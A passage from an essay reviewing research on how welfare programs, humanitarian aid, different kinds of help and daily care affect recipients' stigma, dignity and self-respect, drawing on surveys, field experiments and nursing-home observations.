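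The second part comes closest to self-respect, but it measures shame rather than the belief that one has equal rights. The statements are also about how people would feel if they received the benefit, so those who have never received it have to guess.

Lasky-Fink and colleagues then showed each of 4,376 people a description of one randomly chosen program. Most saw one of six means-tested programs, and the rest saw Social Security, which mainly pays pensions and has no means test. Stigma was 0.31 to 0.74 standard deviations higher for the means-tested programs. Because the programs were assigned at random, differences between them caused this gap, but the means test may not be the only difference that mattered. Workers also pay into Social Security throughout their careers and most recipients are old, so respondents may have seen it as earned.

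The means-tested programs also differed from each other. Internalized stigma was 0.47 standard deviations higher for cash aid to poor families with children than for Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. That difference is slightly larger than the 0.42 gap between conservatives and liberals. The amount of shame therefore doesn't depend only on whether a program has a means test, and a government that has to keep the test can still influence how people feel about claiming.

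Among low-income respondents, those who scored one standard deviation higher on internalized stigma were 18.8 percentage points less willing to apply. The judgment they expected from others was a weaker predictor. Being seen had a large effect in the Abidjan experiment, but nobody was watching people fill in the survey, which may explain the difference. The survey result is only a correlation. Someone who would refuse a benefit for political reasons may say afterwards that they would be ashamed to take it.

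People whose households already received some government assistance reported 0.37 standard deviations less internalized stigma than people whose households received none. Either people who feel little shame are more likely to claim, or people who claim find it less shameful than they had feared. If the second explanation is right, surveys of the general public exaggerate how ashamed recipients are.

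In a further experiment, Lasky-Fink and colleagues tested which features of a program cause stigma. They showed 4,000 people four pairs of invented programs that differed at random in ten features, including the income limit, the kind of benefit and who the recipients were. For each pair, respondents picked the program they would be more ashamed to join, or said there was no difference. They also answered similar questions about the other three parts of the scale.

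The income limit had one of the clearer effects. Programs open only to families of three with incomes up to $10,000 were more stigmatized than programs with a limit of $58,000, by between 3.9 and 4.9 percentage points on each of the four parts of the scale. Stigma was also generally higher when more of the recipients were unemployed, Black, female or immigrants, so a program open to more people might carry less stigma partly because it serves a broader mix of people.

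Stigma rose slightly with other features that make a program easier to use. Respondents were 1.9 percentage points more likely to choose a program as the more shameful one if it gave unrestricted cash instead of goods or services. (Goods from a charity raise different questions, which the next section discusses.) Benefits that lasted up to five years also carried more stigma than those that lasted up to six months.

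Demanding requirements, such as extra documents, made conservatives 3.7 points less likely to pick a program as the more shameful one and liberals 3.2 points more likely. Conservatives may see a benefit they had to work for as more earned, while liberals may take the requirements as a sign of distrust, but the experiment did not test these explanations.

The features were assigned at random, so their effects on people's choices are causal. But the programs were imaginary, and most of the effects were only a few percentage points. Someone comparing two lists of features may also notice an income limit more than a claimant who has never seen another program's rules would.

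### Choosing between universal and targeted support

The case for universal support is indirect, because none of these studies compared the self-respect of people who received a universal payment with that of people who received the same amount through a means test. People expect less shame from programs with higher income limits, they hide a benefit less when their neighbours receive it too, and they are more willing to claim when nobody can see them. A payment that reaches everyone automatically has all these advantages and doesn't require anyone to fill in a form.

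The main disadvantage of a universal payment is its cost. Suppose a government has $100 million a month for a million people, of whom 200,000 are poor. It can give everyone $100, or it can target the payment and give each poor person $500. However, some poor people may not claim a targeted payment. Castell and colleagues cite a rate of 36 percent not claiming the French minimum income for people out of work. At that rate, 72,000 poor people would get nothing.

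The extra $400 matters for self-respect as well as comfort. Rawls counted resources among the social bases of self-respect, and the Dutch interviewees described earlier felt that others could tell they were poor from their appearance. A man who cannot replace his worn-out shoes on $100 a month may feel more shame in the street than he would have in the benefit office. A decent payment targeted at the poor may therefore protect self-respect better than a small payment for everyone, provided that poor people claim it.

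Taxes can ease this trade-off. The government could pay everyone $500 and take $500 back in tax from the 800,000 people who are not poor. The net cost would still be $100 million, and nobody would have to apply as a poor person, because the government would check incomes through the tax system, which covers rich and poor alike. But it would have to collect another $400 million a month, and voters may object to higher taxes even if the payment cancels them out. Like paying only the poor, this arrangement takes money away as people's incomes rise, which may affect how much they work.

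Another argument for targeting is that shame can be useful. If only people in real need are willing to bear it, it keeps others from claiming support. The Abidjan experiment partly supports this argument. Among people who had earned too much to qualify, 82 percent applied in private but only 46 percent in public. However, applications from those who did qualify also fell, from 100 to 72 percent, so more than a quarter of the people the fund was meant to help did not receive support.

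Fafchamps and Sadou Zouleya point out that shame had no benefit in their experiment, because they knew everyone's earnings and could turn down ineligible applicants anyway. A tax office with good records is in a similar position. Where most people work informally and officials cannot check incomes, discouraging false claims would save money. Even then, shame is a poor filter if it deters the wrong people, and *How Costly is Welfare Stigma?* finds that the psychological costs are not distributed in a way that would screen applicants effectively.

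A targeted program can also need some stigma, or at least some strictness, to survive politically. Lasky-Fink and colleagues found that people with lower opinions of recipients were more willing to impose burdens on claimants and less willing to spend money on the poor. These are correlations, but they suggest that a program with few checks could lose the support of the voters who pay for it. Some recipients share those voters' views and may find the benefit acceptable only because they passed a test of need.

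Governments that cannot afford universal support can still make a means test less visible. The evidence is strongest for keeping applications private, since being seen had a far larger effect in Abidjan than any change of wording had in the message trials. For example, governments can let people apply out of sight of their neighbours and pay them in the same way as everyone else. Raising the income limit would probably help a little, but it would cost more.

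Help with forms works too, but offering it may not be enough. Castell and colleagues estimate that a meeting raised claims of income support by 7 percentage points among job seekers who came because they were invited, and would have raised them by 19 points among those who were invited but did not come. So the people who most need help with claiming may be the least likely to come. Where an office already knows who qualifies, it could pay them the benefit without an application and let them decline it.

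## Choosing the form, message and manner of aid

After deciding who qualifies, an aid agency has to choose what to give, how to explain it and how its staff will hand it over. Two families can receive help of the same value and form very different ideas of what the giver thinks of them.

### What recipients find respectful or degrading

Researchers for the Humanitarian Policy Group, part of a London think tank, asked people displaced by six crises what dignity meant to them. *Dignity and humanitarian action in displacement* (Mosel and Holloway, 2019) draws on their 247 interviews and 36 group discussions, most of them with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, Syrians in Lebanon and displaced Filipinos. Two ideas came up in all six places: respect from other people and the ability to provide for oneself.

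Agencies can control how their staff treat people, but emergency aid arrives when people cannot provide for themselves. Many Rohingya said they felt most dignified and least dignified at the same moment, when they crossed the border and local people and charities helped them. Someone had recognised what they had been through, but they also realised they could no longer take care of their families. Part of that loss of dignity came from being in need, and they would have felt it even if no one had helped.

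People talked more about how they received aid than about what they received. In all six places, they found queueing undignified. Several Rohingya said people shouted at them or even hit them with sticks while they waited. South Sudanese women felt humiliated when staff handed them hygiene supplies in front of men queueing for food. In the Philippines, many people in need were too proud to queue. The wealth of aid workers could also hurt. One displaced Colombian said, "We live like this to make them eat well and stay in hotels."

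Recipients did not mind whether an organization was local or foreign, and they complained more about individual staff than about organizations. Sharing an idea of dignity with aid workers did not guarantee that recipients found the aid dignified. In Lebanon, aid workers and Syrians had similar ideas of dignity, but the Syrians found the aid effort undignified. In Bangladesh, aid workers and the Rohingya had different ideas of dignity, yet the Rohingya still felt that the aid effort respected theirs.

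The charity GiveDirectly gave $1,000 by mobile phone to each refugee household in Kiryandongo, a refugee settlement in Uganda. *Dignity and Cash*, by the research organization IDinsight, draws on 61 interviews and one group discussion with refugees there and Ugandans living nearby. Most participants thought the program was fair, and they cared about openness, fairness, timeliness and respectful staff. IDinsight's *Lessons from an unconditional cash transfer program in a refugee community* adds that they appreciated greetings and polite language. GiveDirectly drew lots in public to decide who would enrol first, which satisfied even people who drew a late place. Participants most wanted GiveDirectly to explain more clearly how it selected people.

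IDinsight groups such findings into three ways of respecting dignity: representation (recipients feel seen), agency (they have choices) and equality (staff treat them as equals and reduce differences in power). These cover much of what the displaced people described, but not providing for oneself, which respectful treatment cannot restore.

Accounts like these probably make aid look better than it is. People who have just received $1,000, or hope for more, have a reason to be polite about the giver. *Social acceptability and perceived impact of a community-led cash transfer programme*, a study from Zimbabwe, warns that participants may have praised the program in the hope of continued support. Interviewers also rarely meet people who turned aid down, such as the Kenyan reader of FinDev Gateway's *Beyond “The Poor”* (2024) who recalled declining donated shoes as a child in a slum because the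 donors called them help to the poor. AIDMI (2024), an Indian disaster institute, cites a survey in which 73 percent of aid recipients felt that aid workers treated them with dignity, but for these reasons the true share may well be lower.

### Three explanations for the same payment

In 2017 the psychologist Catherine Thomas and her colleagues gave 565 residents of two poor settlements in Nairobi 400 shillings each, about two days' wages. They randomly varied only the explanation that came with the money. The following table summarizes the explanations, which appear in full in the trial's registry entry, Abraham's *More Than Money* (2017).

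| Supposed giver | People who heard the message | Stated aim | Suggested uses of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty Alleviation Organization | 189 | Help the poor meet basic needs | Debts, rent, clothes, food |
| Individual Empowerment Organization | 174 | Help people pursue their own goals and become independent | A business, job training, art |
| Community Empowerment Organization | 202 | Help people support those they care about | Creating jobs, serving the community, teaching children |

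Participants heard their message twice and answered questions that reinforced it. The first group answered questions about their needs, and the other two about their goals. Participants then rated their confidence in their own abilities and the stigma they felt. According to *‘You can improve the policy by attending to people’s dignity’* (Robson, 2021), the stigma questions included whether other people would see them as "selfish" and "dependent" or as "lucky" and "responsible". Finally, they chose two short videos to watch from a list of four entertainment videos and two that taught business skills.

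Both empowerment messages made people more confident in their abilities and more hopeful of rising in society than the poverty message did. But only the community message significantly reduced stigma and led more people to choose the business videos. Thomas explains this in Stanford News' *'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'* (2020) by saying that people in these crowded settlements do well only if their neighbours do too. The researchers planned the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it may have missed smaller benefits of the individual message.

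Since nobody heard a neutral message, the trial cannot show whether calling people poor lowered their confidence or calling them capable raised it. Participants may also have chosen videos they thought the giver preferred. If that fully explained the results, though, the individual message should have worked at least as well, since it mentioned businesses and training directly.

The results also cover only one session and one small payment. Thomas's dissertation, *Can psychologically and culturally wise narratives of aid better interrupt cycles of poverty and prejudice?* (2022), reports a longer test in rural Niger, where a short video and a guided discussion portrayed women as able to achieve things together with others. The program improved outcomes such as food security a year later. However, the comparison group received no such program, so the discussion itself may have mattered more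 than the way it portrayed the women.

As the previous section described, reassuring wording in Denver did not clearly raise applications for rental assistance compared with plain wording. The result may differ from Nairobi's because the plain postcard did not insult anyone, whereas the poverty message labeled people as poor. Dropping a demeaning label may therefore do more good than adding reassurance to a neutral text. Many agencies use such labels. According to FinDev Gateway, 97 percent of the 30 largest African cash programs have mission statements that stress what recipients lack.

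To find the right message for a new place, Thomas and her colleagues asked recipients to predict which one would best motivate people in their community to build skills. These predictions ranked the messages more accurately than small pilot experiments or participants' own evaluations did. An agency could therefore ask a small group of local people which message would work best before it prints a leaflet.

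Charities may worry that donors give less when recipients sound capable. The researchers told about 1,400 Americans that they might win $100, showed each of them one of the three messages, and asked how much of the prize they would donate. They offered about 37 percent on average, and the message made little difference. Respectful wording is free, but *A dignity framework for respectful development* describes another experiment in which American donors were unwilling to compensate charities for spending money on efforts to respect dignity. A charity can probably rewrite its leaflets without losing donations, but it may struggle to raise funds for staff who would shorten the queues.

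Donors also often want recipients to know who paid. In a trial with about 2,450 very poor women in Pakistan, four payments of $25, together with the information that a foreign donor had paid, improved views of international organizations by about 10 percent (Fajardo-Steinhäuser, 2025, *Soft Power Through (Humanitarian) Aid*). This is further evidence against the old prediction that recipients will dislike their helpers, though the trial measured attitudes to donors and politics, not how the women saw themselves.

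### Food or money from a charity

Supporters of cash aid argue that it respects people because it lets them decide what they need. IDinsight's *The Dignity Report* (2022) calls cash transfers "a more respectful way of doing aid". In a post on Oxfam's blog, *What does ‘Dignity’ add to our understanding of development?*, the researcher Tom Wein writes that critics see patronizing echoes of Victorian alms-giving in cash transfers.

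Cash seems better than nothing. GiveDirectly's *Two years after a $1000 payment* (2022) describes a trial in Kiryandongo in which refugees who received the money reported more self-reliance and psychological well-being than a comparison group. In Burkina Faso, recipients interviewed for *Beneficiaries’ perceptions and reported use of unconditional cash transfers* said cash reduced the stress and shame of having a hungry family. Neither study compared cash with food of the same value.

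Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki (2024) compared food aid with cash aid in *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?*, which reports five preregistered experiments with 3,110 people. They expected food to feel kinder, based on a theory by the anthropologist Alan Fiske. In communal relationships, such as those within a family, people give whatever others need, while in market relationships people should get only as much as they give. Food resembles what a relative might bring, but money resembles a payment, so people who have done nothing to earn the money may feel that accepting it breaks a rule.

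The first experiment took place in Kibera, a poor settlement in Nairobi. Kassirer and colleagues offered 250 people basic foods and another 250 people money to buy such foods. Each offer was worth 600 shillings, about $5, and nobody knew that others were offered something different. Of those offered food, 88 percent collected it, compared with 80 percent of those offered money. When asked how the offer made them feel, 59 percent of those offered food used words such as "loved" or "respected" to describe themselves, compared with 49 percent of those offered money.

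Shame may not explain the difference, because only seven of the 481 people who completed the final survey used words such as "ashamed", though Kassirer and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to admit shame to the organization that had just helped them. A simpler explanation is that nobody learned the value of the aid until the day they collected it. People could expect a bag of flour, sugar and oil to be worth the walk, but "money for food" could turn out to be only a few coins.

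The other four experiments asked Americans to imagine that they could not afford enough food and that someone offered them groceries or money. In all four, they were more willing to accept groceries than money when the offer came from a charity. One experiment, with 764 people, also varied whether the offer came from a charity or the government. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

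| Offer | Willingness to accept | Shame and similar feelings | Feeling cared for, valued and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food from a charity | 6.16 | 3.40 | 4.99 |
| Money from a charity | 5.53 | 3.68 | 4.66 |
| Food from the government | 6.03 | 3.50 | 4.37 |
| Money from the government | 6.17 | 2.94 | 4.16 |

When the government offered aid, people were about as willing to accept money as food, and the money made them less ashamed. Kassirer and colleagues suggest that people who pay taxes feel they have given something in return. The experiment didn't compare taxpayers with others to test this, and a refugee who has never paid tax in the host country may feel no more entitled to its government's money than to a charity's. Government money caused the least shame of any offer, but it also made people feel the least cared for.

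This result is hard to reconcile with the American survey in the previous section, in which people were slightly more likely to call a program shameful if it gave cash. People in that survey compared two invented programs side by side, while people in this study each imagined a single offer in a time of need. Both studies found differences small enough that the way researchers asked the question could have affected the results.

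These experiments do not refute the case for cash, because they measured how people react to an offer, not how they feel after spending the money. A mother may be embarrassed to take money from a charity and still be glad a week later that she could choose whether to spend it on rice or a doctor. The experiments also made food the main need, which favours food over cash. In the Pakistani trial, 93 percent of recipients spent some of the money on food, but 76 percent also bought medicine, which a food parcel could not have supplied. The amount matters too, since $1,000 might pay for a small business but $5 is too little to make anyone self-reliant.

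Even so, supporters of cash may overestimate how much it matters that people get what they prefer. In a Kenyan trial, *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness*, researchers measured how much people valued a farming program compared with cash, then randomly assigned them one or the other. People who got the option they valued more did not have discernibly better psychological well-being or a stronger sense of autonomy. But they had not made the choice themselves, so the trial does not show what happens when an agency asks people what they want and acts on the answer.

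In another trial, 1,070 working mothers in Kibera received cash, time-saving services or neither. *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor* reports that all three groups became happier and less stressed. An agency that surveyed only recipients would have credited its aid with an improvement that also occurred without it.

### Practices meant to show respect

People who work on aid have proposed dozens of other ways to make it more respectful, but researchers have tested few of them. Wein, Perrin and Munthali (2024), in *Affirming Dignity in International Development*, therefore asked people to guess which would work best. First, 70 researchers and aid professionals each chose ten practices from a list of 64. Then 251 Kenyans each chose five of the ten most popular. The table lists the practices in either group's top three.

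| Practice | Professionals who chose it | Kenyans who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the program in workshops with likely recipients | 59% | 43% |
| Judging staff partly on how they treat recipients | 46% | 44% |
| Asking permission for photos and videos | 41% | 36% |
| Meeting recipients in person to explain progress | 31% | 61% |
| Helping local groups speak up or protest about the program | 30% | 53% |
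| Telling the community how well the program is working | 30% | 49% |

The Kenyans chose from a much shorter list, which raises their percentages, so only the order within each column means much. The professionals preferred to involve recipients before a program starts, while the Kenyans put more weight on keeping recipients informed and letting them object once it is running. Only 23 percent of the Kenyans had received charity, but their two most popular practices were the same as those of the rest. All the Kenyans answered online, so the poorest were probably missing.

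Practices that sound respectful do not always have a measurable effect. *A dignity framework for respectful development* describes an experiment in which a charity treated low-income Kenyans with small acts of respect. The acts did not improve recipients' well-being, confidence in their abilities or willingness to help others. Wein and colleagues also cite experiments with calling people by name, letting them choose appointment times and changing how researchers ask for consent. These have not clearly shown promising effects either. Still, the people in Kiryandongo valued greetings, and someone can be glad of a greeting without feeling more capable afterwards. But an agency should not expect politeness to make up for a humiliating queue or an unexplained refusal.

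AIDMI reports that people seem to feel less dignity when an agency leads them to expect a say and then ignores them than when it never consults them, though this finding needs more research. An agency that has already bought its food parcels should not ask recipients what to put in them.

### Planning a single distribution

Suppose a charity has money to help 2,000 families after a flood. It should choose the form of aid first, because this determines how staff can deliver it. Staff can ask some of the families what they lack and check whether local shops sell it. Cash is better if the families need different things and the shops are open, while food is better if nearly everyone needs it or the shops are empty. In Kiryandongo, most people leaned towards cash but some refugees preferred goods, so a charity that can manage both could let each family choose. If the charity gives cash, it should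 state the amount from the start.

The charity then has to choose a message that fits the form of aid. Staff can write two or three explanations, leave out any that call the families needy, and ask a small group of the families which one their neighbours would prefer. The charity might consider paying cash through the government, but the evidence for this comes from Americans who imagined getting it from their own government. It would be a poor choice for people whom the government has mistreated.

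The charity can then plan the delivery. Mobile payments and home delivery both avoid queues, and recipients in Bangladesh, Lebanon and the Philippines said having parcels brought to their homes would be more dignified. If people have to come to a distribution point, they need separate time slots and shade, and women should be able to collect hygiene supplies away from men. Before any of this, staff should explain in person who qualifies and why, including to the families who will get nothing.

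Some failures show up as refusals, but only if staff count how many people collect the aid, rather than how many say they want it. In Kibera, 96 percent of people offered food and 94 percent of those offered money texted back to say that they wanted it, and a clear difference appeared only when it was time to collect. A charity should visit some of the families who never came, since they may be too proud to queue, too ill to walk or no longer in need.

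Recipients who make no suggestions may be content, or they may have stopped expecting anyone to listen. Some people in Kiryandongo told interviewers that "organizations know better what we need", which IDinsight thinks may reflect years of having no choice. Interviewers from outside the charity are more likely to learn why recipients stay silent, because they can promise that answers will not affect future aid.

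Complaints are easier to act on, especially if staff record whether each one concerns the goods, the selection or a particular employee. A rise in complaints just after the charity opens a telephone line for them may only mean that people now think it worth calling.

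## Choosing between solving a problem and equipping the person to solve it

A charity that feeds farmers after a flood can go on bringing food, or it can give them seed and tools to grow their own. Psychologists call the food dependency-oriented help, because it solves the problem for the recipient. They call the seed and tools autonomy-oriented help, because these give the recipient the means to solve it. Paek and Kakkar (2025), in *To Give a Fish or to Teach How to Fish*, asked American managers for examples of both from work. One example of dependency-oriented help was automating a task in someone's spreadsheet without explaining how. An example of autonomy-oriented help was explaining where to click while the other person controlled the mouse.

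According to the proverb, it is better to teach a man to fish than to give him a fish. Many psychologists think this applies to self-respect as well as food. Giving someone a complete answer suggests that they could not have found it themselves, so a hint, which suggests that they can, may be better for their self-respect.

### Help between groups

Nadler (2002), in *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations*, extended the threat-to-self-esteem model from individuals to groups. People's self-image comes partly from their groups, so help from a higher-status group can hurt by implying that their group is inferior. This happens only when people have the groups in mind. A woman whose male colleague fixes her computer may see him simply as a colleague, unless someone has just joked about women and computers.

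In Nadler's model, the kind of help people give and accept depends on whether the difference in status seems stable (likely to last) and legitimate (deserved).

| How the status gap looks | What the higher-status group tends to offer | How the lower-status group tends to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and legitimate | Full solutions | Accepts them |
| Unstable and illegitimate | Full solutions, offered more eagerly to protect its position | Refuses them, or accepts only the means to solve the problem |

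For example, a wife in 1900 might have let her husband handle all their money because they both thought this was natural. Her great-granddaughter is more likely to want to understand the accounts, and to resent a husband who insists on doing them for her. He may insist partly because he feels he is losing status, though Nadler accepts that many helpers act out of sympathy.

If the model is right, a person's willingness to accept help is weak evidence that the help is harmless. The wife in 1900 may have felt no shame because she already believed she was less capable than her husband.

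Nadler's early evidence came from Arab citizens of Israel, many of whom considered their lower status unjust. In a 1999 experiment by Samer Halabi, 164 Arab high school students took a test under a supervisor who introduced himself as either Jewish or Arab. When a Jewish supervisor gave them answers they had not asked for, they rated their current self-worth at 5.2 on average, compared with 6.0 when he gave none. Answers from an Arab supervisor did not lower their ratings.

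In another experiment, 96 students could ask a supervisor for help. Arab students asked a Jewish supervisor less than half as often as they asked an Arab one. Jewish students asked Jewish and Arab supervisors about equally often, although the model predicts that they would avoid help from a lower-status group. Neither experiment varied how stable the status gap seemed.

### Four experiments on unstable status

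*Intergroup Helping as Status Relations* (Nadler and Halabi, 2006) reports four experiments that tested the effects of how stable a group's status is and how strongly people identify with their group. In the first, Nadler and Halabi told 67 Israeli undergraduates that they belonged to one of two groups, both invented, and that their group was worse at combining information. They told some students that people tended to stay in the same group from test to test, and others that people could change groups. The students then tried to solve 20 anagrams, most of them extremely difficult. Some received a note from a supposed member of the better group that offered help and gave four answers.

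Students who received the note rated their mood at an average of 3.2 out of 7 if they thought people could change groups, and 4.6 if they thought people could not. Without a note, the averages were 4.1 and 4.8, a difference small enough to be explained by chance. The three replies from helped students who thought people could change groups all said something like "Thanks, but I can handle it myself", while the six from those who thought the groups were fixed were friendly.

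The second experiment used real groups. At an Israeli high school, 71 Arab students read that Arabs scored lower than Jews on university entrance tests, and that this gap was either constant or narrowing. A supervisor then pointed to the answers to four hard problems. When he had introduced himself as Jewish, students who thought the gap was narrowing rated their mood at 4.3 on average, compared with 5.5 for those who thought it was constant. When he had introduced himself as Arab, the averages were 5.2 and 5.5, which was not a statistically significant difference.

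In the third experiment, 64 Arab students read either a text about Arab contributions to medicine, mathematics and the arts or a neutral text. Those who read about Arab achievements became prouder of being Arab. Their mood averaged 4.3 after help from a Jewish supervisor and 5.4 after help from an Arab one. The supervisor's identity made little difference to the mood of students who read the neutral text.

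Only the fourth experiment included both kinds of help. In it, 56 high school students worked on three arithmetic problems that, unknown to them, had no solution. For each problem, they could refuse help or take either the answer or a hint from a student at a more prestigious school. Beforehand, some were told that the gap between the schools was constant and others that it was narrowing. They also read either praise of their own school or a neutral text. The table shows the average number of problems, out of three, for which students chose each option. The figure for hints is three minus the sum of the other two.

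| What students had read | Refused help | Took the answer | Took a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of their school, gap narrowing | 1.31 | 0.00 | 1.69 |
| Praise of their school, gap constant | 0.36 | 1.21 | 1.43 |
| Neutral text, gap narrowing | 0.50 | 1.43 | 1.07 |
| Neutral text, gap constant | 0.67 | 1.20 | 1.13 |

None of the students who had read the praise and thought the gap was narrowing took an answer, but they took hints at least as often as the other students did. The model predicts this for people who care about their group and think it can catch up.

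Like many of the old experiments on individual helpers, these had only about 14 to 18 people in each condition. In the third experiment, the text's effect on how students reacted to each supervisor's help was statistically significant for their opinion of Jews but not for their mood. People in the first three experiments received only answers, so those experiments can't show that hints would have hurt less. The fourth measured what students chose, not how they felt afterwards.

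### Who gets answers

The people who could benefit most from learning may be the least likely to get the chance. Flynn (2014) describes four experiments by Nadler and Lily Chernyak-Hai on how a person's status affects the help they are offered. In one of them, Israelis working online mostly gave guidance to partners who had supposedly done well on an earlier task, and answers to those who had supposedly done badly. Giving answers could be sensible, because someone who is struggling may not be able to use guidance. But people also saw a request for help as a sign of motivation when it came from a high-status person and as a sign of weakness when it came from a low-status person.

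A poor student who asked to learn the mathematical principles behind a problem impressed observers more than a wealthy student who asked the same. Advising people who need help to ask for instruction is therefore useful, but it leaves them with less power to correct the helper's prejudice. *Gendered help* (Chernyak-Hai, Halabi and Nadler, 2017) found a similar problem for women, who may expect others to give them answers when they fail at something stereotypically masculine.

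Observers, including children, also judge people's competence by the kind of help they receive. Sierksma and Brummelman (2025), in *Here, Let Me Do It for You*, cite Dutch research in which children aged seven and over thought people who received answers were less competent than those who received hints. Children also gave more answers to people they considered less competent. A girl who seems slow at mathematics may therefore get answers instead of practice, and her classmates may take the answers as proof that she is slow.

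Helpers who take over do not always look down on the people they help. Paek and Kakkar surveyed 200 American workers about how they treat their employees. Those who took over problems more often were slightly more likely to give orders without reasons and to behave rudely, but also slightly more likely to say they did everything they could to serve their employees. Those who taught more often were much more likely to share power, with a correlation of 0.67.

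In a survey of another 206 people, those who took over more often gave lower ratings of their employees' confidence and sense of belonging, after Paek and Kakkar adjusted for general beliefs about solving other people's problems. The employees might have rated themselves differently.

### What recipients think of the helper

Shi, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Dependency-Oriented Versus Autonomy-Oriented Help*, ran three experiments with 677 people in China, who read about technological aid to their country from an imaginary Country X. In the first, participants rated Country X's warmth at 5.3 out of 7 when it mainly gave licences and training, but at 3.6 when it mainly gave finished products and parts such as computer chips. They were also more likely to think that Country X wanted to protect its own status when it mainly gave products and parts. However, the text they read called the finished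 products "monopolistic", which may by itself have suggested a selfish motive.

In the third experiment, the kind of aid affected how warm Country X seemed when the aid concerned chip design, but not olive oil. People may look harder for a selfish motive when they depend on something vital. The effect was smaller than in the first experiment, probably because Shi and colleagues did not ask about motives this time. Recipients may therefore be less suspicious in daily life, when nobody prompts them to wonder why they are getting help.

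Gifts of money are harder to classify because the recipient can spend it on this month's rent or on a training course. Sandstrom and colleagues therefore did not assume that a generous gift from someone of higher social class would lower self-esteem. Recipients did feel pitied by richer givers, as described earlier. But among the 331 adults who recalled a real gift, those with richer givers considered them no less generous. People can dislike being pitied without suspecting the giver of wanting power over them.

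### Does teaching protect self-esteem better?

Some experiments support the advice to teach. In *The psychological impact of receiving aid*, Alvarez Durnov (2021) gave 87 people either autonomy-oriented help (hints) or dependency-oriented help (answers). Those given hints felt more competent and more respected, and thought better of the helper. But everyone received help, so hints may also have lowered people's confidence, just by less than answers did.

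The strongest test of the advice is Sierksma and Brummelman's three preregistered experiments with 619 Dutch children aged seven to nine, some of whom received no help. The results give the advice little support. When the experiments were combined, children who received help felt less competent and liked the task less than those who did not, and it made little difference whether they received answers or hints.

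In the first experiment, 251 children at a science museum worked on six puzzles, and a computer told all of them that they had got three wrong. It then told each child that the researcher had decided they needed the correct answer, a hint or no help with the next puzzle. Children who got the answer rated their ability 0.59 points lower on a six-point scale than children who got no help, and those who got a hint rated it 0.42 points lower. The difference between answers and hints was small enough to be due to chance.

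The other two experiments found no significant effect on how children rated their ability, but in the last one, children who had received either kind of help chose fewer difficult puzzles afterwards. Children disliked receiving answers more than hints. In the first experiment, 20 percent of those who got the answer later misreported what help they had received, compared with 2.5 percent of those who got a hint. They may have been embarrassed or confused.

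Hints probably did so little good partly because the children had not asked for them. Hearing that a researcher thought they needed help may have hurt more than the kind of help they got. In an earlier experiment that Alvarez Durnov describes, people could ask for help with difficult puzzles and got one kind or the other at random. Those who received autonomy-oriented help felt more respected and more in control. Teaching may therefore work best for people who want to learn, though adults and children may also respond differently.

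Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Alvarez Durnov studied indigenous families in Panama who received government support, and classed cash as more autonomy-oriented than vouchers because families could choose how to spend it. Cash recipients reported more autonomy than voucher recipients, but they were no more likely to believe their lives could change. People who had recently had skills training believed this more strongly. In a later study, people felt more competent after training, but Alvarez Durnov did not find the expected increase in their sense of autonomy. Families were not randomly assigned to cash or vouchers, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

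### When it is better to solve the problem

People in an emergency don't have time to learn. Alvarez Durnov recommends direct help after disasters and for families who lack food or shelter. He describes Maribel, a Panamanian mother whose family lived on food vouchers. Later, ten people from her community trained in coffee production and taught others, and the group eventually found a buyer in Japan. Maribel still receives vouchers but hopes to stop needing them. She needed both kinds of help, and the training would have been little use to her while her children were hungry.

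Some people will never be able to do the task they need help with. A man who is paralysed from the neck down cannot learn to dress himself, and lessons would only remind him of that. He can still decide what to wear and tell his carer how to help him put it on. Someone recovering from a broken hip, however, may regain her lost abilities with practice.

Many tasks are also not worth learning. Suppose a widow has to sort out her husband's pension, which an adviser could do in 20 minutes or teach her to do in two hours. Teaching her saves the adviser time only if the widow would otherwise need the same help more than six times, and she will probably need it only once. Few people think less of themselves because they can't settle a pension or repair a boiler. A helper who insists on teaching them these tasks wastes their time and may seem to be withholding help.

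Teaching people can itself imply that they are incompetent. A charity that makes a poor mother take a budgeting course before it gives her money assumes that she is poor because she manages money badly. She may budget more carefully than the instructor does. She lacks money, so an unconditional payment would equip her better than the course.

A helper who is unsure whether to solve a problem or teach the person to solve it can offer the options Nadler and Halabi gave their students: an answer, a hint or nothing. The offer is worth repeating even to someone who always takes the answer, because she may be busy or may have decided that she could never learn.

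## Deciding how much to do in daily care and who directs it

Carers who wash, dress or feed someone decide many times a day whether to do a task or leave it to the person. Carers who do too much may leave people less able than before. Those who do only what is needed may still decide when someone gets up, what she wears and who sees her undressed. Researchers have mostly studied how much carers do, while disabled people have campaigned more about who decides.

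### What carers respond to

In the 1980s the psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues watched old people and their carers in three nursing homes in Pennsylvania and two institutions in Berlin. Lukas describes their method in a German dissertation. Observers followed each resident for three minutes at a time and noted every ten seconds what the resident or whoever was with them was doing. They counted washing oneself, or saying that one wanted to, as independent self-care, and asking for help, accepting it or refusing to wash as dependent self-care. They recorded carers as supporting independence when they praised a resident for washing, and as supporting dependence when they urged a resident to accept help or scolded one for washing without it.

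The researchers then checked whether carers' responses depended on what the resident had just done. Suppose carers support dependence in 20 percent of all observations, but in 60 percent of those right after a dependent act. A dependent act then triples the chance of that response. If the figure after an independent act, such as washing oneself, is still 20 percent, that act makes no difference to whether the carer takes over.

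Baltes, Burgess and Stewart observed six staff and the 48 patients on their ward (*Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents*, 1980). Barton, Baltes and Orzech followed 36 residents and 17 staff in another home (*Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, 1980). Baltes, Honn and colleagues observed 40 residents and everyone they dealt with, including visitors and other residents (*On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, 1983). Later, Baltes and Hans-Werner Wahl observed 22 old people in Germany whose relatives or visiting nurses cared for them at home.

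| Setting | What the old people did | What the people around them did |
|---|---|---|
| First nursing home | 66% independent self-care, 10% dependent | 30% supported dependence, 11% supported independence, about half did not respond |
| Second nursing home | Independent self-care 1.4 times as often as dependent | Supported dependence almost four times as often as independence |
| Third nursing home | 19% independent self-care, 3% dependent, about half passive | 15% supported dependence, 3.5% supported independence |
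| Private homes in Germany | Independent and dependent self-care about equally often | Supported dependence about four times as often as independence |

In the second home, staff were three times as likely to support dependence as independence even when a resident had just done something for herself. In the third, people responded consistently when residents depended on others for self-care, but acted no differently when residents cared for themselves.

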